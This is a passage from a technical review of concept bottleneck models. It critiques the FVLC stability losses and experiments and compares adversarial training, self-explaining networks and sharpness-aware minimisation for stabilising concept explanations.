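The concept scores cancel. Each sum has at most $k$ terms, and if $R_1$ limits each coordinate of the noise, each term is at most $R_1$, so the expression is at most $R_1$. Adding $R_1$ to every score attains this bound. Therefore $L_4=R_1$ for every image and every concept layer (again ignoring ties), and its gradient with respect to $\tilde W_c$ is zero. If $R_1$ instead limits the Euclidean length of the noise, only the constant changes, to $R_1/\sqrt k$.

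The layer can still affect the expression by changing which concepts are in the two sets. These changes happen in jumps, which is the difficulty the substitute was supposed to remove. Holding $\rho$ fixed, as the algorithm does in its third step, doesn't help either.

The search also looks for the wrong noise. Adding the same amount to every score is the worst case by this formula, yet it leaves the ranking exactly as it was. The two example vectors, with $k=2$ and noise of up to 0.04 per score, show the consequence:

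| Noise | Top two of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Top two of (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) | $S_2$ for either vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.04, +0.04, +0.04) | unchanged | unchanged | 0.04 |
| (0, −0.04, +0.04) | unchanged | third concept replaces second | 0.02 |

The second kind of noise damages one of the vectors, but the formula scores it as half as bad as the harmless kind. The formula also gives the two vectors identical values in every case, although one is much more fragile.

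SEAT does not have this problem, because Hu and colleagues apply the substitute only to two separate vectors, the original attention and its replacement. The cancellation arises when the second vector is the first plus noise. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) applies the four conditions to attention in graph neural networks. It again adds $\rho$ directly to the vector and builds its surrogate by the same reasoning, so its corresponding term should cancel too.

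A usable penalty follows directly from the gap condition. The penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ 2R_1-(\tilde c_{(k)}-\tilde c_{(k+1)})\big)$$

needs no search for noise, and its gradient raises the $k$-th score and lowers the next one until the gap is wide enough. With $R_1=0.04$ and $k=2$ it is 0 for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.078 for (0.9, 0.051, 0.049). Multiplying all the scores by a constant would also satisfy it, so it would need something like $L_2$ alongside it to fix the scale.

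### Why stable predictions pull away from the vanilla model

$L_3$ does have a gradient, but it acts on something narrower than one might expect. Let $p$ be the class probabilities that the new model predicts, and let $u=W_F\delta$ be the amounts that the noise adds to the class scores. The noise changes the probability of class $i$ to $p_ie^{u_i}/\sum_jp_je^{u_j}$, and the divergence becomes

$$D(y(\tilde c),y(\tilde c+\delta))=\ln\Big(\sum_jp_j\,e^{u_j}\Big)-\sum_jp_j\,u_j.$$

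With the class head frozen, $u$ depends only on the noise, so the concept layer affects the formula only through $p$. $L_3$ can therefore fall below the vanilla model's value only if the predictions differ from the vanilla model's, and $L_1$ penalises that difference.

For small noise, the expression is about half the variance of $u_j$ when class $j$ has probability $p_j$. It approaches zero as the probability of one class approaches 1, so the main way to reduce $L_3$ is to make predictions more confident. This makes them harder to overturn, but it also makes the model overconfident on ambiguous images where its uncertainty was justified.

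With the two-class head, noise of up to 0.1 per concept can shift the difference between the two class scores by up to 0.3. For the vanilla vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the model gives class B a probability of 52.5%, and $L_3$ is 0.0112. For (0.9, 0.051, 0.049), it gives class A a probability of 69%, and $L_3$ is 0.0100. Moving from the first vector to the second lowers $L_3$ by about 0.0013 and raises $L_1$ from 0 to 0.094, an increase about 75 times as large as the reduction in $L_3$.

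Lai and colleagues weight the four terms equally. With equal weights and $k_1=k_2=2$, $R_2=0.1$ and $R_1=0.05$, the vanilla vector for this input has a total loss of 0.0112 + 0.05, before multiplying by the common weight. No other vector has a lower total, because any possible reduction in $L_3$ is much smaller than the resulting increase in $L_2$. But (0.5, 0.3, $t$) has the same total for any $t$ below 0.3, since the third concept is outside the top two and the class head does not use it. The top two concepts stay the same under noise of almost 0.15 per score when $t=0$, but only under noise of less than 0.0005 when $t=0.299$.

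Starting from a random layer may favour the fragile end of that range. When a concept wrongly scores among the top $k$, $L_2$ pulls its score down only until it leaves the top $k$. The concept then stays just below the cut-off unless the other loss terms move it further through the class head. Real training is less tidy because all images share one matrix, but no term in the loss as written rewards a wide gap for any image.

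### What the released code may have optimised

Lai and colleagues nevertheless report that adding $L_4$ greatly improved stability. A term with no gradient could not have done that, so their code probably optimised something other than the printed formula.

Lai and colleagues give differing accounts of what $\delta$ and $\rho$ perturb. In the paper, both are noise on the concept vector, and the project page repeats those formulas. In the README of the released code, however, $\delta$ is a perturbation of the input and $\rho$ is a perturbation of the concept words. The paper's settings partly fit the README, since the parameters for one of the two searches have the prefix "x", the paper's symbol for an input. But in the paper, Lai and colleagues also reject noise on the image because it would take too much computation.

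With noise $\xi$ on the image, $L_4$ would compare $\tilde g(x)$ with $\tilde g(x+\xi)$. The difference in concept $i$ is $\tilde w_i\cdot(b(x+\xi)-b(x))$, where $\tilde w_i$ is that concept's row of the layer. This difference depends on the weights, so $L_4$ would have a gradient, and minimising it would favour rows that respond little to noise. $L_4$ would still be an imperfect measure of ranking, because halving every row halves the term without reordering any concepts. $L_2$ would counteract that shrinking.

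*SATO* (2024) is a precedent for training with a loss that differs from the stated condition. It is a method for making text-to-motion models, which generate human movement from a written description, less sensitive to wording. Its condition on attention uses the same added noise $\rho$, but its training loss uses the attention vector obtained after a perturbation, which is either found by projected gradient descent or made by randomly replacing words with synonyms. *SATO* also unfreezes CLIP's text encoder, so training can change how the model responds to a synonym.

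Noise on the concept words is harder to incorporate into FVLC. A text-to-motion model takes the words as input each time it runs, but a label-free concept model uses them only to compute the CLIP scores to which the vanilla layer is fitted. Afterwards the concept vector is $\tilde W_c\,b(x)$, which takes no text as input. To find the worst change of wording by gradient steps, the code would have to differentiate through the fitting of a new layer for each change, or use a shortcut that the README does not describe.

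Moving the noise to the image would still leave $L_1$ and $L_3$ in conflict. The map from backbone features to class scores is linear, so if the new layer reproduces the vanilla predictions exactly on images whose features span the feature space, it also reproduces them on every noisy version of those images, and $L_3$ again does not improve.

Changing the class head would make more difference. Lai and colleagues released one script for "full FVLC (all losses)" and another that trains only the concept layer, which they call the projection layer. It is not entirely clear from the names whether the full version also adjusts the class head. If it does, training could multiply the concept scores by ten and divide the class weights by ten. Predictions would stay the same, and noise of a fixed size on the concept vector would have a tenth of the effect on the class scores, though $L_2$ would penalise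 the larger leading scores.

The loss labels also differ between the README and the paper. The README lists $L_1$ to $L_4$ as overlap, concept stability, prediction closeness and output stability, so $L_4$ is the term for stable predictions, whereas in the paper it is the term for stable explanations. The README does not specify which pair of vectors each loss compares or where the noise is added. Two files in the released code determine this, `metric.py` for the losses and `attack.py` for the noise search. Until these details are known, the measured stability of FVLC is evidence about the released code, not about the loss as printed in the paper.

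## Experiments on the four-condition method

Lai and colleagues compared FVLC with the vanilla model on four datasets, using the same backbones and almost the same set-up as Oikarinen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Backbone | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures, 10 classes | CLIP's image encoder | 128 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small pictures, 100 classes | CLIP's image encoder | 824 |
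| CUB | Photographs of 200 bird species | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 211 |
| Places365 | Scenes, 365 classes | ResNet-50 | 2,202 |

ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks with 18 and 50 layers. CUB has only about 5,900 training images, compared with one to two million for Places365. The CUB concept list is short because GPT-3 was asked only for the features that matter most in recognising each bird, not for the bird's surroundings or superclasses. CUB also comes with human annotations for 312 attributes, which neither model uses.

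### Disturbances and measures

Lai and colleagues ran seven tests on each dataset. Four applied the disturbances described earlier one at a time: replacing 5% of the concept words with synonyms, replacing 10%, adding noise to the text embeddings, and adding noise to the image. Both kinds of noise had a nominal size of 0.001. Two more tests combined text noise with each level of synonym replacement, and the last combined 10% synonyms, text noise and image noise.

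Two measures record the effect. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the concept vectors before and after the disturbance, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the outputs of the class head, then

$$\text{relative concept change}=\frac{\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert}{\lVert c_1\rVert},\qquad \text{relative output change}=\frac{\lVert y_1-y_2\rVert}{\lVert y_1\rVert}.$$

Lai and colleagues call these Total Concept Perturbation Change (TCPC) and Total Output Perturbation Change (TOPC) in the paper, but in the README of the released code they expand the same letters as "Top Concept Prediction Change" and "Top Overlap Prediction Change". The formulas, which they repeat on their project page, use every entry of both vectors, although the README's names suggest a measure of ranking.

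### Accuracy and stability

FVLC changed about 90% less than the vanilla model on average, and it changed less in all 56 comparisons (seven tests, four datasets and two measures). Each cell below gives the vanilla model's result first and FVLC's second.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | Concept change | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image noise | 86.62 → 86.88 | 0.168 → 0.008 | 0.063 → 0.008 |
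| CIFAR-10, all disturbances | 85.96 → 86.70 | 0.136 → 0.014 | 0.105 → 0.011 |
| Places365, image noise | 43.64 → 43.71 | 0.173 → 0.0015 | 0.081 → 0.0013 |
| Places365, all disturbances | 43.32 → 43.46 | 0.262 → 0.034 | 0.144 → 0.013 |
| CUB, 10% synonyms | 73.97 → 73.92 | 0.232 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.0015 |
| CUB, 5% synonyms and text noise | 73.90 → 73.92 | 0.144 → 0.098 | 0.179 → 0.0015 |

The last row is the exception, with FVLC reducing concept change by only a third, although it reduced output change by 99%. It is unclear why this combination would be so damaging, since FVLC's concept change on CUB was about 0.0105 under 5% synonyms alone and under text noise alone, and only 0.019 when Lai and colleagues combined text noise with twice as many synonyms. The last row's 0.098 would fit its neighbours if it were a misprint for 0.0098. But the conference poster by Lai and colleagues has the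 same value, and three repeats of the experiment gave 0.098, 0.094 and 0.0985, so any error would be systematic.

Two other results from the combined tests are odd. On Places365, FVLC's concept change was 0.0014 under 10% synonyms and 0.0016 under text noise, but 0.027 under both, which is nine times the sum. With 5% synonyms instead of 10%, the combination gave 0.0015. When Lai and colleagues combined 10% synonyms with text noise, FVLC's improvement over the vanilla model was between 89% and 90% on both measures and all four datasets, whereas under text noise alone it ranged from 82% to 99%. They don't comment on either pattern.

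FVLC was more accurate than the vanilla model in 17 of the 28 comparisons, with differences ranging from 0.38 points worse to 1.01 points better. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained their model three times, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.06 points on CIFAR-10, 0.12 on CIFAR-100, 0.29 on CUB and 0.10 on Places365. Most of the differences on CUB could therefore be due to ordinary variation between training runs.

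The largest difference is on Places365 under text noise, where FVLC reached 44.55% and the vanilla model 43.54%. This gap is well outside the usual variation, and FVLC also scored almost a point higher than the undisturbed vanilla model (43.63%). FVLC's training uses no labels and rewards matching the vanilla model's predictions, so there is no obvious reason for it to do better. The advantage disappears when synonyms are added to the text noise.

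Lai and colleagues do not report the accuracy of an undisturbed FVLC on these four datasets, but this matters little because the disturbances hardly affect accuracy. On HAM10000, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, the undisturbed FVLC scored 94.42% and the vanilla model 94.38%. The only evidence they give for stability on HAM10000 is a picture of one image's concepts before and after a disturbance.

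### Repeats with new concept lists

To check that the results did not depend on one concept list, Lai and colleagues generated three new lists and repeated the experiments. The results were very close. Under image noise on CIFAR-10, the vanilla model's concept change was between 0.168 and 0.178 across all four lists, and FVLC's was between 0.0075 and 0.0080.

The repeats are the only indication of how much the numbers vary, because the tables have no error bars. But each run compares a list with a disturbed version of itself, so the repeats don't measure how much an explanation changes from one list to the next.

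The row for the undisturbed vanilla model is identical in all four experiments, with accuracies of 86.32%, 65.42%, 74.23% and 43.63% on the four datasets. Models trained on four different lists would not agree to a hundredth of a point on every dataset, so the row can't be a new measurement in the repeats. Presumably Lai and colleagues carried it over from the first experiment, in which case the vanilla model's accuracy on the new lists is known only under disturbance.

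### Removing parts of the loss

Lai and colleagues also trained FVLC without some of its loss terms. They always kept $L_1$ (agreement with the vanilla model's predictions) and varied which of the other three they included: $L_2$ for agreement with the vanilla model's leading concepts, $L_3$ for stable predictions and $L_4$ for stable leading concepts. The table gives relative concept change, with two values where a row covers two versions of the model.

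| Terms added to $L_1$ | CUB, 10% synonyms | CIFAR-10, image noise | CIFAR-10, all disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model, for comparison | 0.232 | 0.168 | 0.136 |
| $L_2$ alone or $L_3$ alone | 0.408, 0.377 | 0.064, 0.038 | 0.074, 0.079 |
| $L_4$ alone | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.046 |
| $L_2$ and $L_3$ | 0.169 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| $L_4$ with $L_2$ or with $L_3$ | 0.016, 0.016 | 0.012, 0.013 | 0.058, 0.029 |
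| All three | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

$L_4$ is the most effective single term for concept change on every dataset and under every disturbance. The printed formula for $L_4$ has no gradient, so it cannot explain this result.

On CUB, adding only $L_2$ or only $L_3$ made the concepts much less stable under synonyms than those of the vanilla model. The predictions, however, became several times more stable, as the relative output change fell from 0.341 to 0.076 with $L_2$ and 0.045 with $L_3$. This is direct evidence for treating concept stability and prediction stability as separate aims. It also shows that keeping the leading concepts close to the vanilla model's, as $L_2$ does, is not enough to make them stable.

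The terms' benefits also don't simply add up. Under all disturbances together, one of the two pairs that include $L_4$ did worse than $L_4$ alone on all four datasets. The README and the project page state that using all three terms gives the best results, which holds in 39 of 40 cells. The exception is output change on CIFAR-10 under text noise, where the full loss gave 0.0087 and the two pairs with $L_4$ gave 0.0070 and 0.0080.

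A more serious limitation is that no run uses $L_1$ alone. The row with no added terms matches the vanilla model in every cell, so it describes that model and not an FVLC layer trained on $L_1$. Any benefit from the second round of training, or from copying the vanilla predictions, therefore counts toward whichever term was added first.

### What the measures leave out

FVLC's definition uses top-k overlap, but Lai and colleagues report no overlap figures. Their list of settings also omits $k_1$ and $k_2$, although the README mentions a function for computing overlap. Relative concept change is a poor substitute because it doesn't show whether the top concepts stayed the same. Scaling the vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) up by a fifth gives a change of 0.2, about what the vanilla model showed on CIFAR-10 under 10% synonyms, but every concept keeps its rank. Going from (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) to (0.9, 0.049,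 0.051) gives a change of only 0.003, smaller than FVLC's under image noise on CIFAR-10, but replaces one of the top two concepts.

A small enough change does protect the ranking. The smallest change that closes the gap $\Delta$ below the top $k$ has length $\Delta/\sqrt2$. The top-$k$ set is therefore safe whenever

$$\text{relative concept change}<\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\lVert c_1\rVert}.$$

At FVLC's value of 0.008, the gap has to exceed 1.1% of the vector's length. At the vanilla model's 0.168, it has to exceed 24%, which few concept vectors with 128 entries will satisfy. These are worst cases, since a real disturbance usually spreads over many concepts instead of concentrating on the two at the cut-off. FVLC therefore probably keeps the leading concepts in place more often than the vanilla model, but how much more often is unknown.

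The two measures also give direct evidence on only two of the four conditions, stability of explanation and stability of prediction, because both compare a model with itself before and after a disturbance. Testing similarity of explanation would require measuring the overlap between FVLC's explanations and the vanilla model's, and testing closeness of prediction would require measuring the divergence between their outputs. Similar accuracy doesn't establish closeness of prediction, because two models that are each right on about 86.5% of images could still disagree on up to 27% of them if they made their mistakes on different images.

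Finally, the definition applies to every image and to all noise within a radius, but the tests use random noise, which is much milder than the worst noise of the same size. Lai and colleagues search for harmful noise during training but report no test against it.

### Why the vanilla model changes so much

The 90% improvement is measured against a vanilla model whose concepts change by 14% to 17% under image noise of 0.001, which is a very large change for so little noise. Image files usually store each colour in 256 levels of brightness. Noise of 0.001 on normalised pixels is about a sixteenth of one level, or a quarter of a level if "normalised" means only that pixels run from 0 to 1. Rounding a picture to 256 levels introduces errors of about 0.29 levels, so if the vanilla model were this sensitive, saving an image would change its explanation by a similar amount or more.

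The value 0.001 may be ambiguous. Lai and colleagues call it a "radius", but their notation for the text noise would also allow it to be a variance. The standard deviation would then be 0.03, or around two brightness levels on normalised pixels, which is still very faint.

The baseline that Lai and colleagues report looks too high compared with later work by an overlapping group. In *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis*, Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025) measured the same quantity for a label-free model, calling it the Concept Faithfulness Score. They searched for the most harmful noise of up to 6/255 per pixel, nominally about 24 times as large as 0.001. The concept vectors changed by 0.33 to 0.60 on four medical datasets, only two to four times the change that Lai and colleagues report for tiny random noise. The comparison is rough, since the figures can't simply be scaled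 down when the backbone and images were different and the response flattens as the noise grows.

One explanation is that the "before" and "after" vectors came from two separately trained concept layers. This is practically unavoidable when testing changes of wording, because a synonym can't affect the concept scores until the layer is retrained. Each training run starts from random weights, and unless both runs used the same ones, some of the measured change would appear even without synonyms. Testing image noise doesn't require retraining, since one can add the noise and run the same model twice. Neither the paper nor the README specifies which procedure Lai and colleagues followed, so what follows is inferred from the numbers.

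Two training runs could produce the baseline even if their concept scores were almost perfectly correlated. Suppose each concept's scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between the two runs is $r$. The typical relative concept change between them is then $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, which equals 0.168 when $r=0.986$. Without standardised scores the change could be larger, because the vanilla training loss rescales each concept's scores before comparing them with CLIP's. Doubling a concept's row of weights therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not constrain two runs to the same scale.

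Several results fit this explanation:

- The vanilla model's concept change is about the same for image noise (0.138 to 0.173 across datasets) as for text noise (0.136 to 0.153), although the two enter the pipeline at opposite ends.
- FVLC's output change on CIFAR-100 is between 0.0045 and 0.0046 under 5% synonyms, 10% synonyms, text noise and image noise alike. A quantity that barely depends on the disturbance probably has some other source.
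- Adding only $L_2$ reduced concept change under image noise on CIFAR-10 by at least 60%. Neither $L_1$ nor $L_2$ involves any noise, and a close copy of the vanilla layer should be about as sensitive as the original. But two layers trained to copy the same target will resemble each other.
- On CUB, the vanilla model's outputs changed by 34% under 10% synonyms, while its accuracy went from 74.23% to 73.97%. Refitting the class head along with the concepts would preserve accuracy in this way.

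Variation from retraining doesn't explain all the results. If retraining added the same amount of variation to every test, no test should show a change smaller than that amount. On CIFAR-100, the vanilla model changed by only 0.101 under 5% synonyms but by 0.138 under image noise, so retraining can account for at most part of the change under image noise. Doubling the share of synonyms nearly doubled the change, which suggests that wording has a real effect. On CIFAR-10, the vanilla model changed less under all disturbances together (0.136) than under image noise alone (0.168) or 10% synonyms alone (0.199). That order recurs in all three repeats, so it isn't chance, and neither retraining nor real sensitivity explains it.

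With 10% synonyms on CIFAR-10, the vanilla concept vector moved by about 20% of its length and FVLC's by about 0.1%. If the vectors have similar lengths, FVLC's must have differed from the vanilla model's by at least about 10% of that length before or after the change of wording. If Lai and colleagues refitted the vanilla model to the new words and then trained FVLC to copy it, FVLC did not copy it closely. If they kept the original vanilla model as the target, the new words could not have affected FVLC under the printed loss, so the test could not have shown FVLC to be unstable.

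Two simple controls would separate these possibilities. The first would train the vanilla layer twice on the same images and words, with different random starting weights, and measure the relative concept change between the two results. The second would add the image noise to a single trained layer and measure the same change. If the first value were near 0.15 and the second near zero, most of the improvement under image noise would come from more reproducible training, which is useful but different from resistance to noise.

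## Other ways to train a stable concept layer

FVLC trains a new model to copy a finished vanilla model. The four methods in this section have no model to copy, so they don't address similarity of explanation or closeness of prediction, the two FVLC conditions that tie the new model to the vanilla one. They address only stability, each under a different kind of disturbance. Two of them use human concept labels as their reference, so where such labels exist, they avoid inheriting a vanilla model's mistakes.

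### Concept weights that act like a linear model's coefficients

The oldest of the four predates the concept bottleneck model by two years. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a network that computes a class score as

$$f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the score of concept $i$ and $\theta_i(x)$ is its weight. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear class head, the weights are the same for every image. Here a second network computes them afresh for each input, so a concept can count towards a class in one picture and against it in another. The explanation consists of the concept scores together with these weights.

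Without some restriction the weights would explain nothing, since a deep network could change them arbitrarily from one input to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require that inputs with similar concept scores get similar weights. Near any input $x_0$, there should be some constant $L$ for which

$$\lVert\theta(x)-\theta(x_0)\rVert\le L\,\lVert h(x)-h(x_0)\rVert.$$

This is hard to enforce directly, so they train with a substitute, the gradient penalty

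$$\mathcal L_\theta=\big\lVert\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_h(x)\big\rVert,$$

where $J_h(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the concept scores with respect to the input. The second term is the gradient that $f$ would have if the weights were constants. When the penalty is zero, a tiny change to the input affects the class score just as it would in a linear model with coefficients $\theta(x)$. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda\mathcal L_\theta$, with a further term that shapes the concepts.

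The product rule shows what the penalty leaves out. The gradient of $f$ is $\sum_i\theta_i\nabla h_i+\sum_i h_i\nabla\theta_i$, so

$$\mathcal L_\theta=\Big\lVert\sum_i h_i(x)\,\nabla\theta_i(x)\Big\rVert.$$

The weights can change without penalty as long as their changes cancel. Suppose two concepts both score 1 on a group of similar images, and their weights are $1+s(x)$ and $1-s(x)$. The class score is always 2 and the penalty is always zero, but the weights can change from (1.9, 0.1) on one image to (0.1, 1.9) on the next. The original requirement rules this out because the concept scores do not change.

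Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability separately from the penalty, by searching the neighbourhood of each test input for the point that changed the weights most relative to the change in the concept scores. On a breast-cancer dataset and on COMPAS, a set of risk scores for reoffending used in American bail decisions, they found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as $\lambda$ varied, although the penalty often improved accuracy as well. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty.

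They also compared their networks with methods that explain a trained model from outside, such as LIME and SHAP, and found their own explanations much more stable. If anything, the test was harder on their networks, because gradients could guide the search for the nearby input that changed the explanation most. For the other methods, they had to search by trial and error, with 40 tries for LIME and 200 for the rest.

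One of their tests would also be useful for concept bottleneck models. They removed a concept by setting its weight to zero, recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell, and checked whether removing concepts with larger weights caused larger falls. Applying this test to FVLC would show whether the highest-scoring concepts affect the prediction.

The penalty does not help FVLC. With a fixed linear class head, $\nabla\theta_i=0$, so the penalty is zero however erratic the concept scores are. Self-explaining networks use it to stabilise the weights given the scores, but FVLC's stability of explanation concerns the scores themselves. The penalty also does not ensure stability of prediction, because a linear function with large coefficients still changes quickly.

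Later work on these networks focused mostly on what the concepts mean. The network learns them without labels or names, so people have to interpret each one from the training images on which it scores highest. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) includes the example of a dashboard-camera dataset where background features dominated the learned concepts and traffic lights were ignored. The survey adds that the gradient penalty lowers task performance, although on MNIST the drop was only 0.4 points. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021) extended the design to time series, where the question is whether one series helps to predict another.

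### Adversarial training of the concept predictor

A small change to an image can remove a concept from the explanation, add one that the image does not show, or do both, without changing the predicted class. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, call these erasure, introduction and confounding. In their example, the score for bone spurs in a knee X-ray rises sharply while the severity grade stays the same. A doctor who trusted the explanation might prescribe drugs or surgery for a problem the patient does not have.

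Such changes are possible even on CUB, which has more classes (200) than concepts (112), because the correct class only has to keep the highest score.

As a defence, Sinha and colleagues train the concept predictor $g$ on the most damaging version of each image. With $c_i^*$ the human concept labels, $y_i$ the true class, $\ell$ the prediction loss and $w_1,w_2,w_3$ adjustable weights, the objective is

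$$\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[w_1\,\ell\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+w_2\,\ell\big(g(x_i),c_i^*\big)+w_3\max_{\lVert\tilde x-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g(\tilde x),c_i^*\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for a nearby image $\tilde x$ on which the concept scores are as wrong as possible, and the outer minimization trains the model to predict the concepts correctly on that image too. Training updates only $g$ in the first half, then both stages at a lower learning rate in the second. Sinha and colleagues call this schedule "hybrid" because it is a compromise between training the stages in sequence and training them jointly.

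Unlike FVLC's printed loss for stable explanations, the last term sends a gradient to the concept predictor, because it compares the scores on the altered image with fixed labels and so nothing cancels. It also uses the worst disturbance for each image and applies it to the image itself, so the training covers the backbone's effect on the disturbance.

The paper's main text uses the concept loss in the last term, but the pseudocode in the appendix uses the class loss, which would train for stable predictions rather than stable concepts. The large gains in concept stability fit the main text's version better.

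Sinha and colleagues tested the models on 500 images per dataset, leaving out those with a wrong class or very poor concept scores. On CUB the results were:

| Training | Concepts erased | Concepts introduced | Concept sets' overlap after confounding | Class error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 | 19% | 13% |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 | 24% | 7% |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 0.25 | 21% | 11% |
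| Joint, adversarial | 32% | 13% | 0.49 | 27% | 19% |
| Hybrid, adversarial | 23% | 23% | 0.54 | 28% | 18% |

The overlap is the Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts present both before and after the change divided by the number present at either time. An overlap of 0.54 is a large improvement, though still far from perfect. The ordinary joint model had an overlap of 0.51 when Sinha and colleagues used disturbances that did not target the concepts, so adversarial training roughly undoes the extra harm from targeting them.

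Hybrid adversarial training raised the class error from 21% to 28% and the concept error from 11% to 18%, or from about 12 wrong concepts per bird to about 20. The appendix nevertheless describes the errors of the ordinary and adversarially trained models as similar. This tradeoff is awkward for an explanation, since the user gets concepts that are harder to alter but more often wrong to begin with.

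On the knee X-rays, hybrid training cut successful erasures from 54% to 1% and the average shift in concept scores under confounding from 0.7 to 0.0019, while concept error fell slightly. The reduction in the shift, more than 300-fold, looks almost too good. The model may be truly insensitive, or training may have left the search without a useful gradient to follow, which is a familiar problem in this field. Sinha and colleagues report no test with a gradient-free search.

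The permitted size of the disturbance is also unclear. The paper states that pixels run from 0 to 1, but the limits are 0.2 for birds, 10 for X-rays and 30 for digits, so at least two must use a different scale. At a limit of 0.5 on CUB, erasure succeeded for 99% of concepts in the ordinary joint model and 36% in the hybrid adversarial one.

In FVLC's terms, this method addresses stability of explanation under changes to the image. It measures whether concepts cross the threshold for being "present", not whether the top $k$ concepts stay the same. Stability of prediction should follow to some extent, since the class depends only on the concept scores, but the tests cannot measure it because they hold the class fixed.

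*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) refines adversarial training by aiming each adversarial example at one randomly chosen attribute. A disturbance aimed at one attribute often damages others because the model has learned spurious links between them. This training made the damage to other attributes much smaller. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that a bottleneck gives some protection against disturbances in the latent space of the image generator used in its tests, but makes the model more vulnerable to disturbances of the concepts. Of the ten bottleneck designs that Sinha and Zhang compare, they credit only two with robustness to perturbation.

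### Learning from noisy concept labels

A concept layer can also be unstable because its training labels were wrong. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability. On CUB, flipping 20% of the labels reduced class accuracy from 74.3% to 50.3%, and flipping 40% reduced it to 4.0%. The concept scores seemed much less affected, with accuracy falling from 96.5% to 91.6% and then to 85.4%. Wrong class labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels.

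The averages hide a very uneven pattern. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts meet this definition. Some concepts always will, unless all fall equally, so the interesting result is the size of the gap:

| Labels flipped | Susceptible concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66.5% accurate | 99.0% accurate |
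| 40% | 39.6% accurate | 98.6% accurate |

At both noise levels, the susceptible 23% of concepts accounted for more than 90% of all concept errors. In 189 of the 200 bird classes, the five concepts with the largest weights in the class head were all susceptible. Correcting a single highly susceptible concept raised class accuracy by about ten percentage points at noise levels of 20% and 30%.

Park and colleagues suspect that these concepts are rarer or more ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that the model answers "absent" whenever it is unsure, since its accuracy of 39.6% is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question. Its errors would then fall on the features that a bird does have, and those are likely to carry the largest weights.

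#### Sharpness-aware minimisation

To reduce the damage during training, Park and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training method that replaces the usual loss with its worst value in a small region around the current weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \ell(w+\varepsilon).$$

At each update, the method first moves the weights by $\tilde\varepsilon=\rho\,\nabla\ell(w)/\lVert\nabla\ell(w)\rVert_2$, a step of length $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, whereas a model that has memorised wrong labels tends to be in a sharp minimum. For a simplified two-layer network, Park and colleagues show that a close variant of the method acts like a penalty on large activations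 and large final-layer weights.

SAM is similar to FVLC because changing a linear concept layer by a matrix $E$ shifts the concept vector by $E\,b(x)$, so perturbing the weights also perturbs the concept scores. Unlike FVLC, SAM compares the perturbed scores with labels, as adversarial training does.

On CUB, SAM raised class accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 points with 20% of labels flipped and 1.0 point with 40% flipped. The gain was largest on clean data, so resistance to wrong labels was not the main benefit. The susceptible concepts still improved by about four points at both noise levels, while the others hardly changed. At 30% noise, SAM had much higher concept accuracy than the established alternative, symmetric cross-entropy (90.0% against 81.6%), but no advantage in class accuracy (26.6% against 27.0%).

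#### Correcting concepts when the model is in use

In the second part of the method, the model ranks its concepts by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when a concept's score is near 0.5, and a person supplies the true values of the most uncertain ones. The table gives class accuracy on CUB.

| Labels flipped | No correction | 5 at random | 5 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain, with SAM |
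|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

Choosing which concepts to correct by their uncertainty works far better than choosing at random. Park and colleagues emphasise that five corrections nearly restore the accuracy of a model trained on clean labels, but they compare against a clean model with no corrections, which reaches 81.8% when it also gets five. At 40% noise, corrections help very little because the class head has also learned from the wrong labels. Even replacing all 112 concepts with their true values raised accuracy to only 53.1%.

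People also make mistakes when they correct a model. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* simulates this by flipping each answer with a probability of up to 20%. The paper uses a measure that summarises performance over a series of corrections. On CUB, with 20% of answers flipped on average, a version of the model that accounts for the error rate scored 93.7, while the other models scored at most 84.0.

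None of this directly addresses any of FVLC's four conditions. Park and colleagues perturb the training data rather than the input or the concept vector, and they measure accuracy without measuring how far an explanation moves. The closest connection is to the stability of explanations when a concept is reworded, since rewording changes the training targets in a label-free model.

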